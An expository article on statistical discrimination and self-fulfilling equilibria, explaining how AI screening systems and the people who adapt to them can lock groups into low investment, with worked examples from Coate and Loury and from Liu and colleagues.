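# Self-fulfilling equilibria between AI evaluators and the people who adapt to them

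## How being judged changes what people do

Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that occurs when someone judging individuals uses their group membership in place of missing information about them, even without disliking the group. Economists have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly in hiring, but the same reasoning applies to university admission, lending and other decisions based on imperfect signs of skill or reliability. One branch of the theory covers how people respond to the judgment they expect. If an employer expects little of a group and therefore rewards its members' skill less reliably, fewer of them may find it worthwhile to become skilled, making the low expectation correct. Machine-learning systems now make or inform many such decisions, and computer scientists have been adapting the theory to them since about 2018.

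### An applicant and a course

Suppose a woman wants a job as a data analyst, and the employer screens applications with an AI system. Before applying, she must decide whether to take a course that would make her good at the work. The course would cost her €4,000 in fees and lost earnings, and the job is worth €10,000 to her. The system can't measure her ability directly, so it evaluates her using her CV, a test result and some written answers.

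The screening system is an *evaluator*, a person or AI system that uses imperfect signs of skill to decide who gets a reward. The course is an *investment*, which is effort that makes a person more skilled. Rehearsing stock answers is *imitation*, which raises the score without improving skill. People who have invested are *qualified*, and the share of a group that has invested is its *qualification rate*, written π.

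Her decision depends on two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the evaluator accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. If these are 80% and 30% for her group, the course raises her chance of getting the job by 50 percentage points. That difference, TPR − FPR, is the *incentive gap*, Δ. Half of €10,000 is €5,000, which is more than the course costs, so she pays. In the notation of *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a person with cost C who would gain a reward w invests exactly when w(TPR − FPR) > C.

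This condition depends on how much the course raises her chance of acceptance, not on how high that chance is. If an evaluator accepts 95% of qualified people and 90% of unqualified people, she is likely to be accepted either way. The course adds only five percentage points, worth €500, so she would do better to skip it. An evaluator that rejects nearly everyone also gives her little reason to take the course, because qualifying barely improves her chances.

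Costs vary from person to person. If G(c) is the share of a group whose cost is below c, the qualification rate comes out as π = G(wΔ). The evaluator in turn adjusts to π, because the same test result is better evidence of skill in a group where skill is common. How much evidence it needs depends on what mistakes cost. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, work through an employer who loses twice as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one, and who should therefore hire only people with at least a two-thirds probability of being qualified. So π affects the acceptance rule, the rule fixes Δ, and Δ determines the next π. When a belief about a group and the response of its members keep each other correct, the result is a *self-fulfilling equilibrium*. ("Belief" is the economists' word. For an AI system it means an estimate and nothing more.)

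All this assumes that applicants know roughly what Δ is for people like themselves. Liu and colleagues suppose that applicants infer it from how their group has fared so far, which is plausible only in some settings.

### Phelps: signals that say less about one group

Edmund Phelps's *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972) and Kenneth Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973) founded the field. Writers often cite them together, although the two papers give different explanations. Most later work relies on Fang and Moro's survey, *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (2010), to distinguish them.

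Phelps treats skill as fixed. An employer sees a noisy score and knows the average skill of the applicant's group. The best estimate of her skill is a weighted average of the two, where the weight on the score is

σ² / (σ² + σ_ε²),

with σ² the variance of skill within the group and σ_ε² the variance of the noise. Take two groups that both average 50. In the first, noise and skill vary equally, so the weight is one half and a person who scores 70 gets an estimate of 60. In the second, the noise variance is three times as large, the weight falls to a quarter, and the same score yields 55. The effect reverses below the average: a score of 30 produces estimates of 40 and 45. People with good scores lose by belonging to the noisier group and people with bad scores gain. (Phelps also considered a second case, in which the scores are equally informative and one group really does have lower average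 skill. Fang and Moro find it theoretically uninteresting, since it assumes the inequality it ends up with.)

The two groups earn the same on average if pay equals the estimate, but not once the decision is yes or no. In an example from Patty and Penn, half the men and half the women are qualified. A test passes 80% of qualified men and 20% of unqualified men. It is less informative for women, passing 60% of those who are qualified and 40% of those who are not. A man who passes is qualified with probability 4/5, and a woman who passes with probability 3/5. An employer with the two-thirds standard therefore hires every man who passes and no women, even though it has no preference between men and women and makes no error of inference.

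If skill is fixed, the problem is the test, and the natural remedy is a better test. But suppose people choose how much skill to acquire. The men in this example face an incentive gap of 60 points and the women a gap of zero. Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz added investment to Phelps's model in 1983. In Fang and Moro's presentation of their version, a worker invests in proportion to the weight employers put on the score. With the weights of a half and a quarter above, members of the noisier group would invest half as much. The groups would then differ in skill too, even though they started with the same abilities.

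### Arrow: identical groups, different outcomes

In Arrow's model, the groups have the same abilities and the same costs of acquiring skill, and employers can test both equally well. According to Fang and Moro, the model requires three assumptions. Employers can see group membership for free, finding out whether an individual is skilled costs them something, and they start with some idea of how common skill is in each group.

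Two groups with the same costs of becoming skilled can end up with different shares of skilled workers. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100, unskilled work pays 20, and a test that reveals skill costs the firm 10. If firms expect half of the first group to be skilled, they expect to run two tests for each skilled worker they find, at a cost of 20, and competition leads them to offer that worker 80. If they expect a fifth of the second group to be skilled, they expect to run five tests, at a cost of 50, and can offer only 50. Becoming skilled therefore raises pay by 60 in the first group and 30 in the second. If becoming skilled costs less than 60 for half the people in each group and less than 30 for a fifth, then half of the first group and a fifth of the second will invest. The firms' expectations were correct for both groups, so even a firm with no prejudice has no reason to change its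 offers.

The groups could swap places, or both could be at 50%, and the result would still be an equilibrium. Arrow's own model has a flaw. Fang and Moro point out that an unskilled worker would never apply for the skilled job, because he is bound to fail the test and would give up the unskilled wage by applying. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury fixed this in 1993 with fixed wages and a noisy score, and most later work builds on their version. In their model, low expectations do harm through the chance of acceptance (Δ), whereas in Arrow's they do so through pay.

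Arrow's explanation is the one that matters for evaluators whose judgements change the people they judge. In his model the evaluator's expectation helps cause the fact it describes, whereas in Phelps's the applicant's skill is fixed, however much the evaluator's decision affects her. The models also differ on whether discrimination is wasteful. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic 2023) describes a cynical reading of Phelps, in which discrimination is regrettable but efficient given the available information. That reading does not fit Arrow's model, where the low outcome is a failure of coordination. In Coate and Loury's version, employers and workers would both prefer the outcome with more investment, and the other group would lose nothing.

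The result is usually wasteful, but not always. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) combines the two explanations by letting an employer choose how closely to look at two workers competing for one promotion. Suppose that, at their current levels of effort, one worker is productive 80% of the time and the other 60%. The employer saves attention by favouring him unless she turns out strictly better. In the paper's numerical example, he gets the promotion 74% of the time when the two are equally productive. Working harder would then raise her chance of promotion by 8.1 percentage points, while slacking would lower his by 9.8. If each worker would work hard for a gain of 9.8 points but not for 8.1, he works and she does not, so it makes sense for the employer to look mainly at him. When looking closely is moderately difficult, this lopsided arrangement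 can be the most profitable one for the employer, who then has no reason to change it.

Arrow's theory explains how an inequality between groups lasts better than it explains how it began. It assumes the groups are identical, so it can't explain why one group rather than another ends up worse off, and the starting beliefs have to come from history. Patty and Penn consider this a real gap, since nothing in the theory explains why employer and worker should both attach importance to a trait that is otherwise irrelevant to either.

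### A prediction that is biased and correct

In the example above, firms correctly estimate that a fifth of the second group is skilled. Such an evaluator can be perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that of the people it gives a 40% chance of being qualified, 40% are. An auditor who compared its forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, call such outcomes "justified", in quotation marks, because each side's behaviour exactly confirms the other's expectations. They add that a common fairness rule, requiring employers to treat people with similar investments similarly, does not help either. The rule takes the investments as given, even though people choose them.

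A belief is "biased" here if it matches the group as it is but not as it would be under a different belief. The employer is right that a fifth of these people are skilled, but their tendency not to acquire skills is a response to the employer's expectations, not a fixed trait. If the employer had expected half of them to be skilled, half would have become skilled.

*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) studies a different problem, in which employers are simply wrong about a group. Let p be the true share of highly productive workers and q the share that employers believe in. A highly productive worker is worth 1 and any other worker 0. With no information about individuals, employers pay everyone q. With full information, average pay is p. Because p doesn't depend on what employers believe, information raises the pay of a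 group they underrate and lowers the pay of one they overrate.

An employer who believes that 20% of a group is qualified when the true figure is 50% will find that the people it hires from the group do better than forecast, and it can correct its belief if it keeps records. If the belief has caused the true figure to be 20%, the records will match the forecast, and more data about the group will only make the estimate more precise. Better information about *individuals*, however, can widen the incentive gap. Liu and colleagues prove that if some rule could separate the qualified from the unqualified without error, only one equilibrium with any qualified people would remain, and in it everyone whose cost is below the reward invests.

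A false estimate can also become true because people respond to it. An evaluator may start by estimating a group's rate at 20% when it is actually 50%, and use that estimate long enough for the next cohort to notice and stop paying for courses. By the time anyone checks, the estimate may have become correct. The outcome seems to depend on whether the evaluator corrects the estimate before the group responds to it.

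### From labour economics to machine learning

Early research on algorithmic fairness mostly treated people's traits as fixed and asked how evenly a program's errors fell across groups. In the economics of discrimination, the trait is often something people choose, which Patty and Penn regard as the largest difference between the two fields. The economists' ideas began to enter computer science with Hu (2017), *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market*, which used their phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", and with the fuller model that Hu and Chen presented at the 2018 Web Conference. In 2019, Liu and colleagues adapted Coate and Loury's model for machine learning, replacing the single test score with any number of features, the pass mark with any decision rule, and the employer with an institution that updates its model on each new population. Legal arguments about deployed systems have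 since drawn on the older theory too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses Phelps and Arrow to explain how a model trained on representative data can still have a discriminatory effect, and argues that this is true of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending.

This raises two questions. The first is how the signals, the effort and expense of adapting, and the evaluator's rule must combine to create the loop in which a low expectation holds a group back. The second is what designers should build an evaluator to optimise. The usual answer is accuracy on the current population, but a prediction can meet that standard by causing the outcome it predicts.

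## How a low expectation makes itself true

Coate and Loury built their model of fixed wages and noisy scores in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) to study employment quotas. They fixed wages because paying two groups differently for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect, while unequal treatment in assigning better jobs is harder to see.

### The model

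Many identical employers draw workers at random from the same population, which contains two groups. Every worker can do the basic job, but only qualified workers can do the better one, which everybody wants. Each worker knows what it would cost her to become qualified, and the distribution of costs, G, is the same in both groups. She decides whether to invest in becoming qualified before she knows which employer she will meet. That employer sees her group and a noisy score, but not whether she invested, and decides whether to give her the better job.

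The employer gains from a qualified worker in that job and loses from an unqualified one. It should accept her if the probability p that she is qualified is at least loss / (gain + loss). Bayes' rule gives the odds:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [f_q(θ) / f_u(θ)],

where π is the share of her group that the employer believes to be qualified, and f_q(θ) and f_u(θ) measure how common her score θ is among qualified and unqualified people. Higher scores are relatively more common among the qualified, so the best rule is a pass mark, s. The lower π is, the better a score has to be to make up for it, and the higher the employer sets s.

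If F_q(s) and F_u(s) are the shares of qualified and unqualified people who score below the pass mark, the incentive gap is

Δ = TPR − FPR = F_u(s) − F_q(s).

The gap is zero when the pass mark is so low that everyone gets the job, and also when it is so high that nobody does. As the pass mark rises between these two points, the gap grows to a single peak and then shrinks.

Since the pass mark depends on the employer's belief π, so does the gap, which can be written Δ(π). With w again the value of the job, the belief is correct only if

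π = G(wΔ(π)).

Group membership does not appear in this equation, so if it has only one solution, both groups end up there. If it has several, identical groups can settle at different ones.

### An example with three scores

Suppose a test has three possible results: A (clear pass), B (unclear) and C (clear fail). Of qualified people, 40% score A and 60% score B. Of unqualified people, 20% score B and 80% score C. The job is worth 1 to everyone, and people's costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of people who invest equals the incentive gap. A good hire earns the employer 1 and a bad hire costs it 3, so it hires only when it is at least 75% confident that the person is qualified.

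| Who gets the job | TPR | FPR | Incentive gap Δ | Share who invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| A only | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 40% |
| A and B | 100% | 20% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

An A proves that someone is qualified and a C proves that they aren't, so the employer only has to decide about B. If it believes that 80% of a group is qualified, it expects 480 qualified and 40 unqualified people out of every 1,000 applicants to get a B. Someone with a B then has a 92% chance of being qualified, so the employer accepts people with a B. This means it accepts everyone who is qualified and 20% of those who aren't. The gap is 0.8, so 80% of the group invests, as the employer believed.

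If the employer believes that 40% of the group is qualified, it expects 240 qualified and 120 unqualified people with a B. Only 67% of people with a B would then be qualified, which is not enough, so the employer rejects them. The gap falls to 0.4, and 40% of the group invests. This belief is therefore also correct, although the test, the costs, the job and the stakes have not changed.

If an employer expects a share π of a group to be qualified, a B implies a probability of 3π / (1 + 2π) that the person who earned it is qualified. This probability reaches 75% when π is 50%, which is the tipping belief. If the employer expects less than half of the group to be qualified, 40% will become qualified, and if it expects more than half, 80% will.

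### When low expectations reduce investment

An employer can shut people out without reducing their reason to invest. Patty and Penn use a three-score test in which qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to get the unclear result. Suppose 60% of both get a B, while the other qualified people get an A and the other unqualified people get a C. Accepting B then raises the true positive rate from 40% to 100% and the false positive rate from 0% to 60%. The gap between the two rates stays at 40 points, so the reason to invest doesn't change. A low expectation means this group gets fewer jobs, but it doesn't create a loop, because investing doesn't make a B any more likely. In the main example, investing does make a B more likely, so accepting B adds 60 points to the true positive rate and only 20 to the false positive rate.

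The same reasoning applies to a continuous score. Raising the pass mark slightly removes the people who were just above it. This narrows the gap in pass rates between qualified and unqualified people if a score at the margin is more common among the qualified. Coate and Loury's formulas imply that this happens exactly when π is below the confidence the employer requires, meaning that the employer would turn down a member of the group if it knew nothing else about them. Above that level, a slightly lower opinion makes the employer a little stricter with a group it had been accepting by default, which increases the return to investing. In this model, then, low expectations reinforce themselves in selective settings, where bad hires are expensive relative to how common skill is.

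Coate and Loury also give a condition for several equilibria to exist. For some pass mark, the share of people who invest in response must be larger than the share the employer has to believe will invest before it chooses that mark. When this holds, the equation has at least two solutions in which some people invest. It holds in the example, because the employer accepts B if it believes 50% will invest, and accepting B leads 80% to invest. In the general model, it always holds if the job is worth enough to workers, or if the gain from a good hire is large enough compared with the loss from a bad one.

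There is also a solution in which no one is qualified, provided nobody can become qualified for free. Employers who think that no one in a group is qualified accept no one, so no one invests. The three-score example has no such solution, because only qualified people can score an A, and even an employer who expected no one to be qualified would have to accept someone with that score. A conclusive score like this sets a minimum for the share of the group that is qualified, which is 40% in this example.

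*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models young researchers who can either study their field in depth or use AI to produce papers without understanding them. Recruiters see each researcher's list of papers and interview result. Everyone who understands the field passes the interview, but so do some who don't. If nobody studies in depth, recruiters know that everyone who passed was lucky. They then hire no one, however much they value understanding, as long as papers alone don't justify a job. A single researcher who did study would look the same as the lucky ones and be rejected with them. Whenever the model has an equilibrium with deep study, it also has one in which nobody studies in depth.

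### Stability and tipping points

Some solutions would not last, but the 40% and 80% outcomes are both stable when each cohort responds to a rule that the employer based on the previous cohort. If the employer starts out believing that 49% invest, it rejects B, 40% of the next cohort invests, and the rate stays there. If it starts at 51%, the rate goes to 80% and stays there.

The example has a third equilibrium at exactly 50%. There, the employer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting people who score B. If it accepts a quarter of them, the gap is 0.5 and half the group invests. But if the employer's estimate is even slightly off, the group moves to 40% or 80%. Coate and Loury doubt that such an unstable belief could support lasting discrimination. In their general model, the zero-investment equilibrium is stable, but guaranteeing a second stable equilibrium requires somewhat stronger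 assumptions.

Pal and Park studied how likely a group is to end up in the bad outcome, which cannot be determined from stability alone. They simulated small populations of applicants and recruiters, who copied whichever of their peers were doing better and very occasionally tried something new. When the interview was accurate and recruiters valued understanding enough, many applicants learned to study in depth, even though the bad outcome remained possible throughout. When the interview caught only half of those who lacked understanding, the most able applicants rarely learned to study in depth.

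In the simulations, a good equilibrium can also decay. In one version, the most able applicants can use AI to produce an exceptional number of papers. While they all study in depth instead, recruiters never see a CV with that many papers, so being willing to accept one does them no harm, and that willingness can spread by chance. Once it has spread, studying in depth is no longer worthwhile for these applicants. When Pal and Park barred recruiters from accepting such CVs, deep study among the most able rose again.

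*The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) finds that a group can keep a good reputation after conditions turn against it, and that better conditions may not help a group whose reputation is poor. The three-score example behaves the same way when the value of the job changes. If the value rises from 1 to 1.2, the share of a low-equilibrium group that invests rises from 40% to 48%, which is still too few for the employer to accept B. At 1.25 the share reaches 50%, the employer starts accepting B, and everyone invests. A group in the high equilibrium stays there until the value drops below 0.625. Between 0.625 and 1.25, the outcome depends on which equilibrium the group started in.

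A change of mood may not be enough to free a group from a bad equilibrium. *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* (Kim and Loury, 2018) argues that models without a time dimension misleadingly make such an equilibrium look like a bubble that could burst at any moment. Suppose that a tenth of the group is replaced each year and that the employer goes by the investment rate of the whole group. To raise that rate from 40% to above 50%, three cohorts in a row would have to invest at a rate of 80% while the employer was still rejecting B. If people apply only once, when they enter the market, half the investors in each of those cohorts could expect a loss.

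### Why nobody gains from the low outcome

| Per 1,000 applicants | High equilibrium | Low equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 800 | 400 |
| Score A (all qualified) | 320 | 160 |
| Score B | 520, of whom 480 qualified (92%) | 360, of whom 240 qualified (67%) |
| Score C (none qualified) | 160 | 480 |
| Accepted | 840, of whom 800 qualified | 160, all qualified |
| Employer's payoff | 800 − (3 × 40) = 680 | 160 |

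The employer earns 0.68 per applicant in the high equilibrium and 0.16 in the low one. Applicants also do better in the high equilibrium, averaging 0.52 after investment costs instead of 0.08. Every applicant gains at least 0.2, including those who never invest. The same ranking holds throughout Coate and Loury's model, so the low outcome is a coordination failure that persists because no one can escape it by acting alone.

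An applicant can't correct a low expectation of her group on her own, because much of the benefit of her investment goes to other people. Each person who becomes qualified makes a B slightly better evidence that others in her group are qualified, but she gets nothing for that, so she has no reason to take it into account. Fang and Moro trace the multiple equilibria to this spillover.

An employer can't either. If a single firm started accepting B from the low group, it would make another 240 good hires and 120 bad ones, and its payoff would drop from 160 to 40. Workers would not respond by investing more, since they don't know which employer they will meet. The optimistic firm would therefore be at a disadvantage against its competitors. Coate and Loury leave open whether this would change if workers could seek out firms with a better opinion of them.

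By contrast, a single employer that dealt with its own workforce and understood the mechanism would try different standards to test its beliefs, as Coate and Loury note. A company that sells a screening system to many employers may be closer to that position than any of its customers. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, study a designer who publishes a rule before people choose and has to stick to it, whereas models of statistical discrimination usually have each side respond to what it expects of the other. In the three-score example, a designer who could commit to accepting B would go straight to the high equilibrium.

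### Why an audit finds nothing wrong

An auditor would find that the system screening the low group is perfectly calibrated. It gives people who score A a 100% chance of being qualified, people who score B 67%, and people who score C zero, and all three forecasts match the outcomes. In the high equilibrium the forecasts are 100%, 92% and zero, and they also match.

Another common check is how well the score ranks people. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen qualified person outscores a randomly chosen unqualified one, counting ties as half. It is 0.94 in both equilibria, because it doesn't depend on how many people are qualified.

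The auditor might then ask whether a more lenient rule would be more profitable. On past data, or in a short trial with people who have already decided whether to invest, accepting B cuts the employer's payoff from 160 to 40. That result is correct for those applicants, but it doesn't apply to later ones who know about the new rule, with whom the payoff would be 680.

Comparing groups reveals more. If one group is in the high equilibrium and the other is in the low one, the employer accepts all the qualified people in the first group and only 40% of those in the second. But a worse test for the second group could produce the same difference, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. If both groups are in the low equilibrium, the comparison shows no difference. Patty and Penn make a related point about fairness criteria in general, that the employer's rule may satisfy them in one equilibrium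 and violate them in another.

In medicine, a low expectation can make itself true without affecting the patient's effort. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

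They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then either it hasn't changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, but the parallel with hiring is close. A hiring system trained on a group that is already at 40%, and then used to apply much the same rule as before, will be calibrated both before and after because it leaves the group at 40%.

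Van Amsterdam and colleagues would rather monitor how treatment and patients' outcomes change, ideally by giving the model to only some care-givers, chosen at random. In hiring, randomising among employers who recruit from the same people would miss the feedback loop, because applicants respond to the rule they expect to face across the whole market. A trial would need to compare separate labour markets and run long enough for people to change their plans.

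### Three objections

Economists have objected that a better contract would eliminate the low equilibrium. Ryoo's *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch* (1995) suggests a bond that workers forfeit if they turn out to be unqualified. In the three-score example, suppose anyone who takes the job must deposit 1.1. An unqualified person would gain a job worth 1 but lose the deposit, so she would not take the job. The employer could then accept everyone willing to pay the deposit, regardless of their score or its beliefs about their group. Investing would guarantee the job, so everyone whose cost of investing is below 1 would invest.

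Ryoo concludes that the contracts in Coate and Loury's model might not survive in a real market. His own model avoids the problem by making workers unsure of their own ability, which he says leaves no room for a better contract. But it also assumes that employers start out underrating the ability of minority workers. His model therefore supports statistical discrimination as a theory, but not the particular result that correct beliefs can hold a group back.

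A more practical reply is that such bonds are hard to use. The deposit has to be larger than the job is worth, which for the data analyst in the earlier example means more than €10,000. Somebody also has to establish that a worker was unqualified, and an employer that keeps the deposit has an interest in finding that she was. Lenders come closest to using bonds when they ask for collateral. The objection seems to narrow the theory more than refute it. The trap is most plausible where applicants have little money to put down, or where the quality of their work is hard to prove.

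Another objection is that there is no conflict between the groups. They "could live in separate islands", as Fang and Moro put it, so it is hard to see why anyone would resist the disadvantaged group's move to the high equilibrium. Andrea Moro and Peter Norman answered this in 2004 with a model in which firms need workers in both kinds of job and compete for them on pay. When more people in one group become skilled, skilled workers become less scarce and their pay falls. Firms then raise the pass mark for the other group, whose members have less reason to invest.

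Groups can end up specialising in different jobs as a result, even when there is only one equilibrium in which they behave alike. The disadvantaged group can't solve this by coordinating better, because if it invested as much as the other group, the rewards would change for both. Onuchic notes that the dominant group may benefit from the other's treatment. So the conclusion that nobody gains from the low outcome depends on having enough good jobs for everyone who qualifies, at a fixed wage. It probably doesn't hold where places are limited, as in many university admissions.

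The last objection is that people may not know the rule they face. Penn and Patty assume that individuals know the designer's rule and how scores depend on behaviour, but few applicants know this much about a commercial screening system. However, people may get close to an equilibrium just by copying others. In Pal and Park's simulations, people only copy those who are doing better, and the populations still learn patterns of study and hiring close to the equilibria.

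Not knowing the employer's rule can help or hurt a group, depending on what people assume instead. Suppose that in the three-score example some of the group know the rule, and the rest assume the gap is 0.6 whatever the employer does. When the employer rejects B, 40% of the informed and 60% of the uninformed invest. The overall rate stays below 50%, and the low equilibrium survives, only if more than half the group is informed. If the uninformed assume a gap of 0.4 instead, the low equilibrium always survives, and the high one survives only if at least a quarter of the group knows that the employer accepts B.

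## One trained model judging groups whose signals differ

In Coate and Loury's model, identical groups end up unequal because employers can see each person's group and set each group its own pass mark. Applying the same rule to everyone would remove that inequality if skill showed up the same way in both groups, but often it doesn't. Liu and colleagues point out that letters of recommendation tend to describe competent men and women differently, and that a student's extracurricular activities depend partly on what the family can afford. In their model, the same rule applies to everyone, and the groups become unequal because it identifies skill better in one group than in another.

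### The retraining loop

In each round, the institution first fits its model to the current population. Liu and colleagues assume that it knows exactly how many people in each group are qualified and what their features look like. It picks the rule with the highest total payoff among those its model can express. A new cohort responds to the Δ that this rule gives their group, which produces new qualification rates, and the institution fits the model again.

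The model allows many features instead of one score. It also links the groups, which don't affect each other in Coate and Loury's version. Because the institution adds up its payoff across everyone, a change in one group's investment can change the rule that all groups face.

### When one rule suits everyone

If a rule classifies everyone perfectly, there is only one equilibrium in which anyone is qualified. In that equilibrium, 80% of each group invests if w = 0.8 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

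The result still holds with small errors, at least for a single group. Suppose a rule exists that accepts 99% of qualified people and 1% of unqualified people, and that a good decision gains as much as a bad one loses. Liu and colleagues' theorem then implies that a group that starts between 10% and 90% qualified will end up at 72% or more. The institution may not use that rule, but any rule it does use must be at least as profitable, which keeps Δ at 0.9 or above. The guarantee weakens for more extreme starting points, because when almost nobody is qualified, the institution loses very little by rejecting everyone.

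### A cut-off that suits one group

In an example from Microsoft Research, a university admits students by SAT score, but no single cut-off suits both groups of applicants. Qualified students score above 1200 in the blue group and above 1500 in the orange group. The university starts with a cut-off of 1400, which excludes some qualified blue students and gives blue students less reason to invest. The next year it finds fewer qualified blue students with scores between 1200 and 1500, so it raises the cut-off to 1500, and blue students invest even less.

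Liu and colleagues give a numerical example of the same kind. Scores run from 0 to 1, and qualified students score above 0.4 if they are blue and above 0.8 if they are orange. A place is worth 0.6, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the groups are the same size. The university gains as much from admitting a qualified student as it loses from admitting an unqualified one. Anyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.8 is qualified if blue and unqualified if orange, so the university has to decide whether to admit students in that range.

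Admitting the band and rejecting it are both stable policies. If the university admits the band, it judges every blue student correctly, and 60% of them invest. But it also admits half of the unqualified orange students, so only 30% of orange students invest. With 1,000 students in each group, the band then contains 400 qualified blue students and 350 unqualified orange ones, so the university does better by admitting it. If the university rejects the band, 60% of orange students invest, but only 20% of blue students do. The band then contains 133 qualified blue students and 200 unqualified orange ones, so the university does better by rejecting it.

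Another equilibrium has a cut-off of about 0.57, and 43% of each group invests. At those rates, the band contains as many qualified blue students as unqualified orange ones, so the university does equally well with any cut-off in the band. If either rate changes slightly, the university will move the cut-off all the way to 0.4 or 0.8.

### Groups with no built-in disadvantage

SAT scores in this example overstate the skill of orange students, so some inequality is unsurprising. Liu and colleagues get the same pattern when neither group has any such advantage. Suppose the institution sees a test result and some written answers, both measured relative to the average. A blue applicant is qualified if

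0.81 × test + 0.59 × written answers

is above zero. For orange applicants the weights are the other way round. Each group's features follow a bell curve that looks the same in every direction, and the groups are equally large and have the same costs.

If the weights are drawn as arrows on a graph with the two features as its axes, the blue and orange arrows are 18 degrees apart. In this model, a rule's error rate for a group is the angle between the rule's arrow and the group's, divided by 180 degrees. Blue weights therefore misjudge 10% of orange applicants. The true positive rate for orange applicants is 90%, the false positive rate is 10%, and Δ is 0.8. With w = 0.8 and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcomes are:

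| Weights in the model | Δ, blue | Blue qualified | Δ, orange | Orange qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue weights | 1.0 | 80% | 0.8 | 64% |
| Equal weights | 0.9 | 72% | 0.9 | 72% |
| Orange weights | 0.8 | 64% | 1.0 | 80% |

Suppose the institution has 1,000 applicants in each group, uses the blue weights, and considers switching to the orange weights. After switching, it would accept 80 fewer qualified blue applicants and 64 more qualified orange ones. It would also accept 20 more unqualified blue applicants and 36 fewer unqualified orange ones. Overall, it would accept 16 fewer qualified people and 16 fewer unqualified people. If the institution gains more from a qualified hire than it loses from an unqualified one, it should keep the blue weights. By the same reasoning, an institution that starts with the orange weights should keep those.

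Equal weights are also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If blue applicants are even slightly ahead, the next refit moves to the blue weights, and the rates go to 80% and 64%. The institution has no reason to prevent this, because if a good hire gains 2 and a bad one loses 1, it earns 2,716 at either stable equilibrium and 2,708 at the balanced one. The total number of qualified people is the same in all three cases, so in this example the shared model only affects which group they come from.

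A modest difference in group size breaks the symmetry. With these payoffs, if the blue group is more than about 10% larger than the orange group, the orange weights are no longer stable, and the institution ends up with the blue weights whatever weights it starts with. A minority would then be at a disadvantage because of its size alone.

Differences in cost can have a similar effect. Suppose blue applicants' costs are spread between 0 and 1.33, so only 60% of them would invest even under a perfect rule. The blue weights are no longer stable, because they would leave more orange applicants qualified (64%) than blue ones. Under the orange weights, 80% of orange applicants and 48% of blue applicants invest. The shared model therefore widens the gap from 20 points under a perfect rule to 32.

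The balanced outcome is also unstable in a model where people join or leave a service depending on how accurate its predictions are for their group. Saig and Rosenfeld (*Evolutionary Prediction Games*, 2025) prove that if the provider always retrains to the most accurate model for its current users, every stable outcome has only one group left. A mixed population can be an equilibrium, but any small change sets off a drift towards one group or the other. They also show that a provider who knows the balanced mix can stabilize it by giving more training weight to whichever group has fallen below its share.

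### Why the system can cycle

If a bad hire loses more than a good one gains, an institution using the blue weights now benefits from giving up 16 qualified people to avoid 16 unqualified ones, so it switches to the orange weights. Orange investment then rises to 80% and blue investment falls to 64%, which makes the blue weights more profitable again. The system never settles, and each group's investment alternates between 80% and 64%. An auditor would find the orange group behind in one round and the blue group behind in the next.

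The cycle depends on the institution switching its weights completely at every refit. If it moved them only a degree or so each time, it would approach equal weights and stay close to them, with both groups near 72%. Staying there is also slightly more profitable than either extreme when bad hires are the costlier mistake. Smaller steps would not help where good hires matter more, because each step would lead away from equal weights.

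Two other papers describe conditions under which retraining converges. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) treats Coate and Loury's one-score model as a retraining problem. It finds that if wages are low enough and some technical conditions hold, an employer who keeps adjusting the hiring rule to the current workforce will always reach a stable rule. Low wages help because people then respond less strongly to each change in the rule.

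Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the response is strong. In his basic model, the outcome is a fixed component plus β times the prediction, and the institution applies a penalty of strength δ to large predictions. Retraining converges if |β| < 1 + δ. If β is −1.5, predictions swing back and forth, and each swing is 1.5 times the last without a penalty but only three quarters of the last with δ = 1. The drawback is that the penalty also changes where the predictions settle. Hardt's result doesn't carry over directly to Liu and colleagues' model, where people respond to an accept-or-reject rule and a tiny change in the population can completely change the best rule.

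### Separate models for separate groups

One remedy is to train a separate model for each group, which Liu and colleagues call decoupling. In the example with two features, blue and orange applicants would each be judged with their own group's weights, and 80% of each group would invest. Liu and colleagues prove that if each group has a perfect rule of its own, decoupling leaves no group with a lower qualification rate than under a shared model. If no perfect shared rule exists, at least one group ends up with a higher rate.

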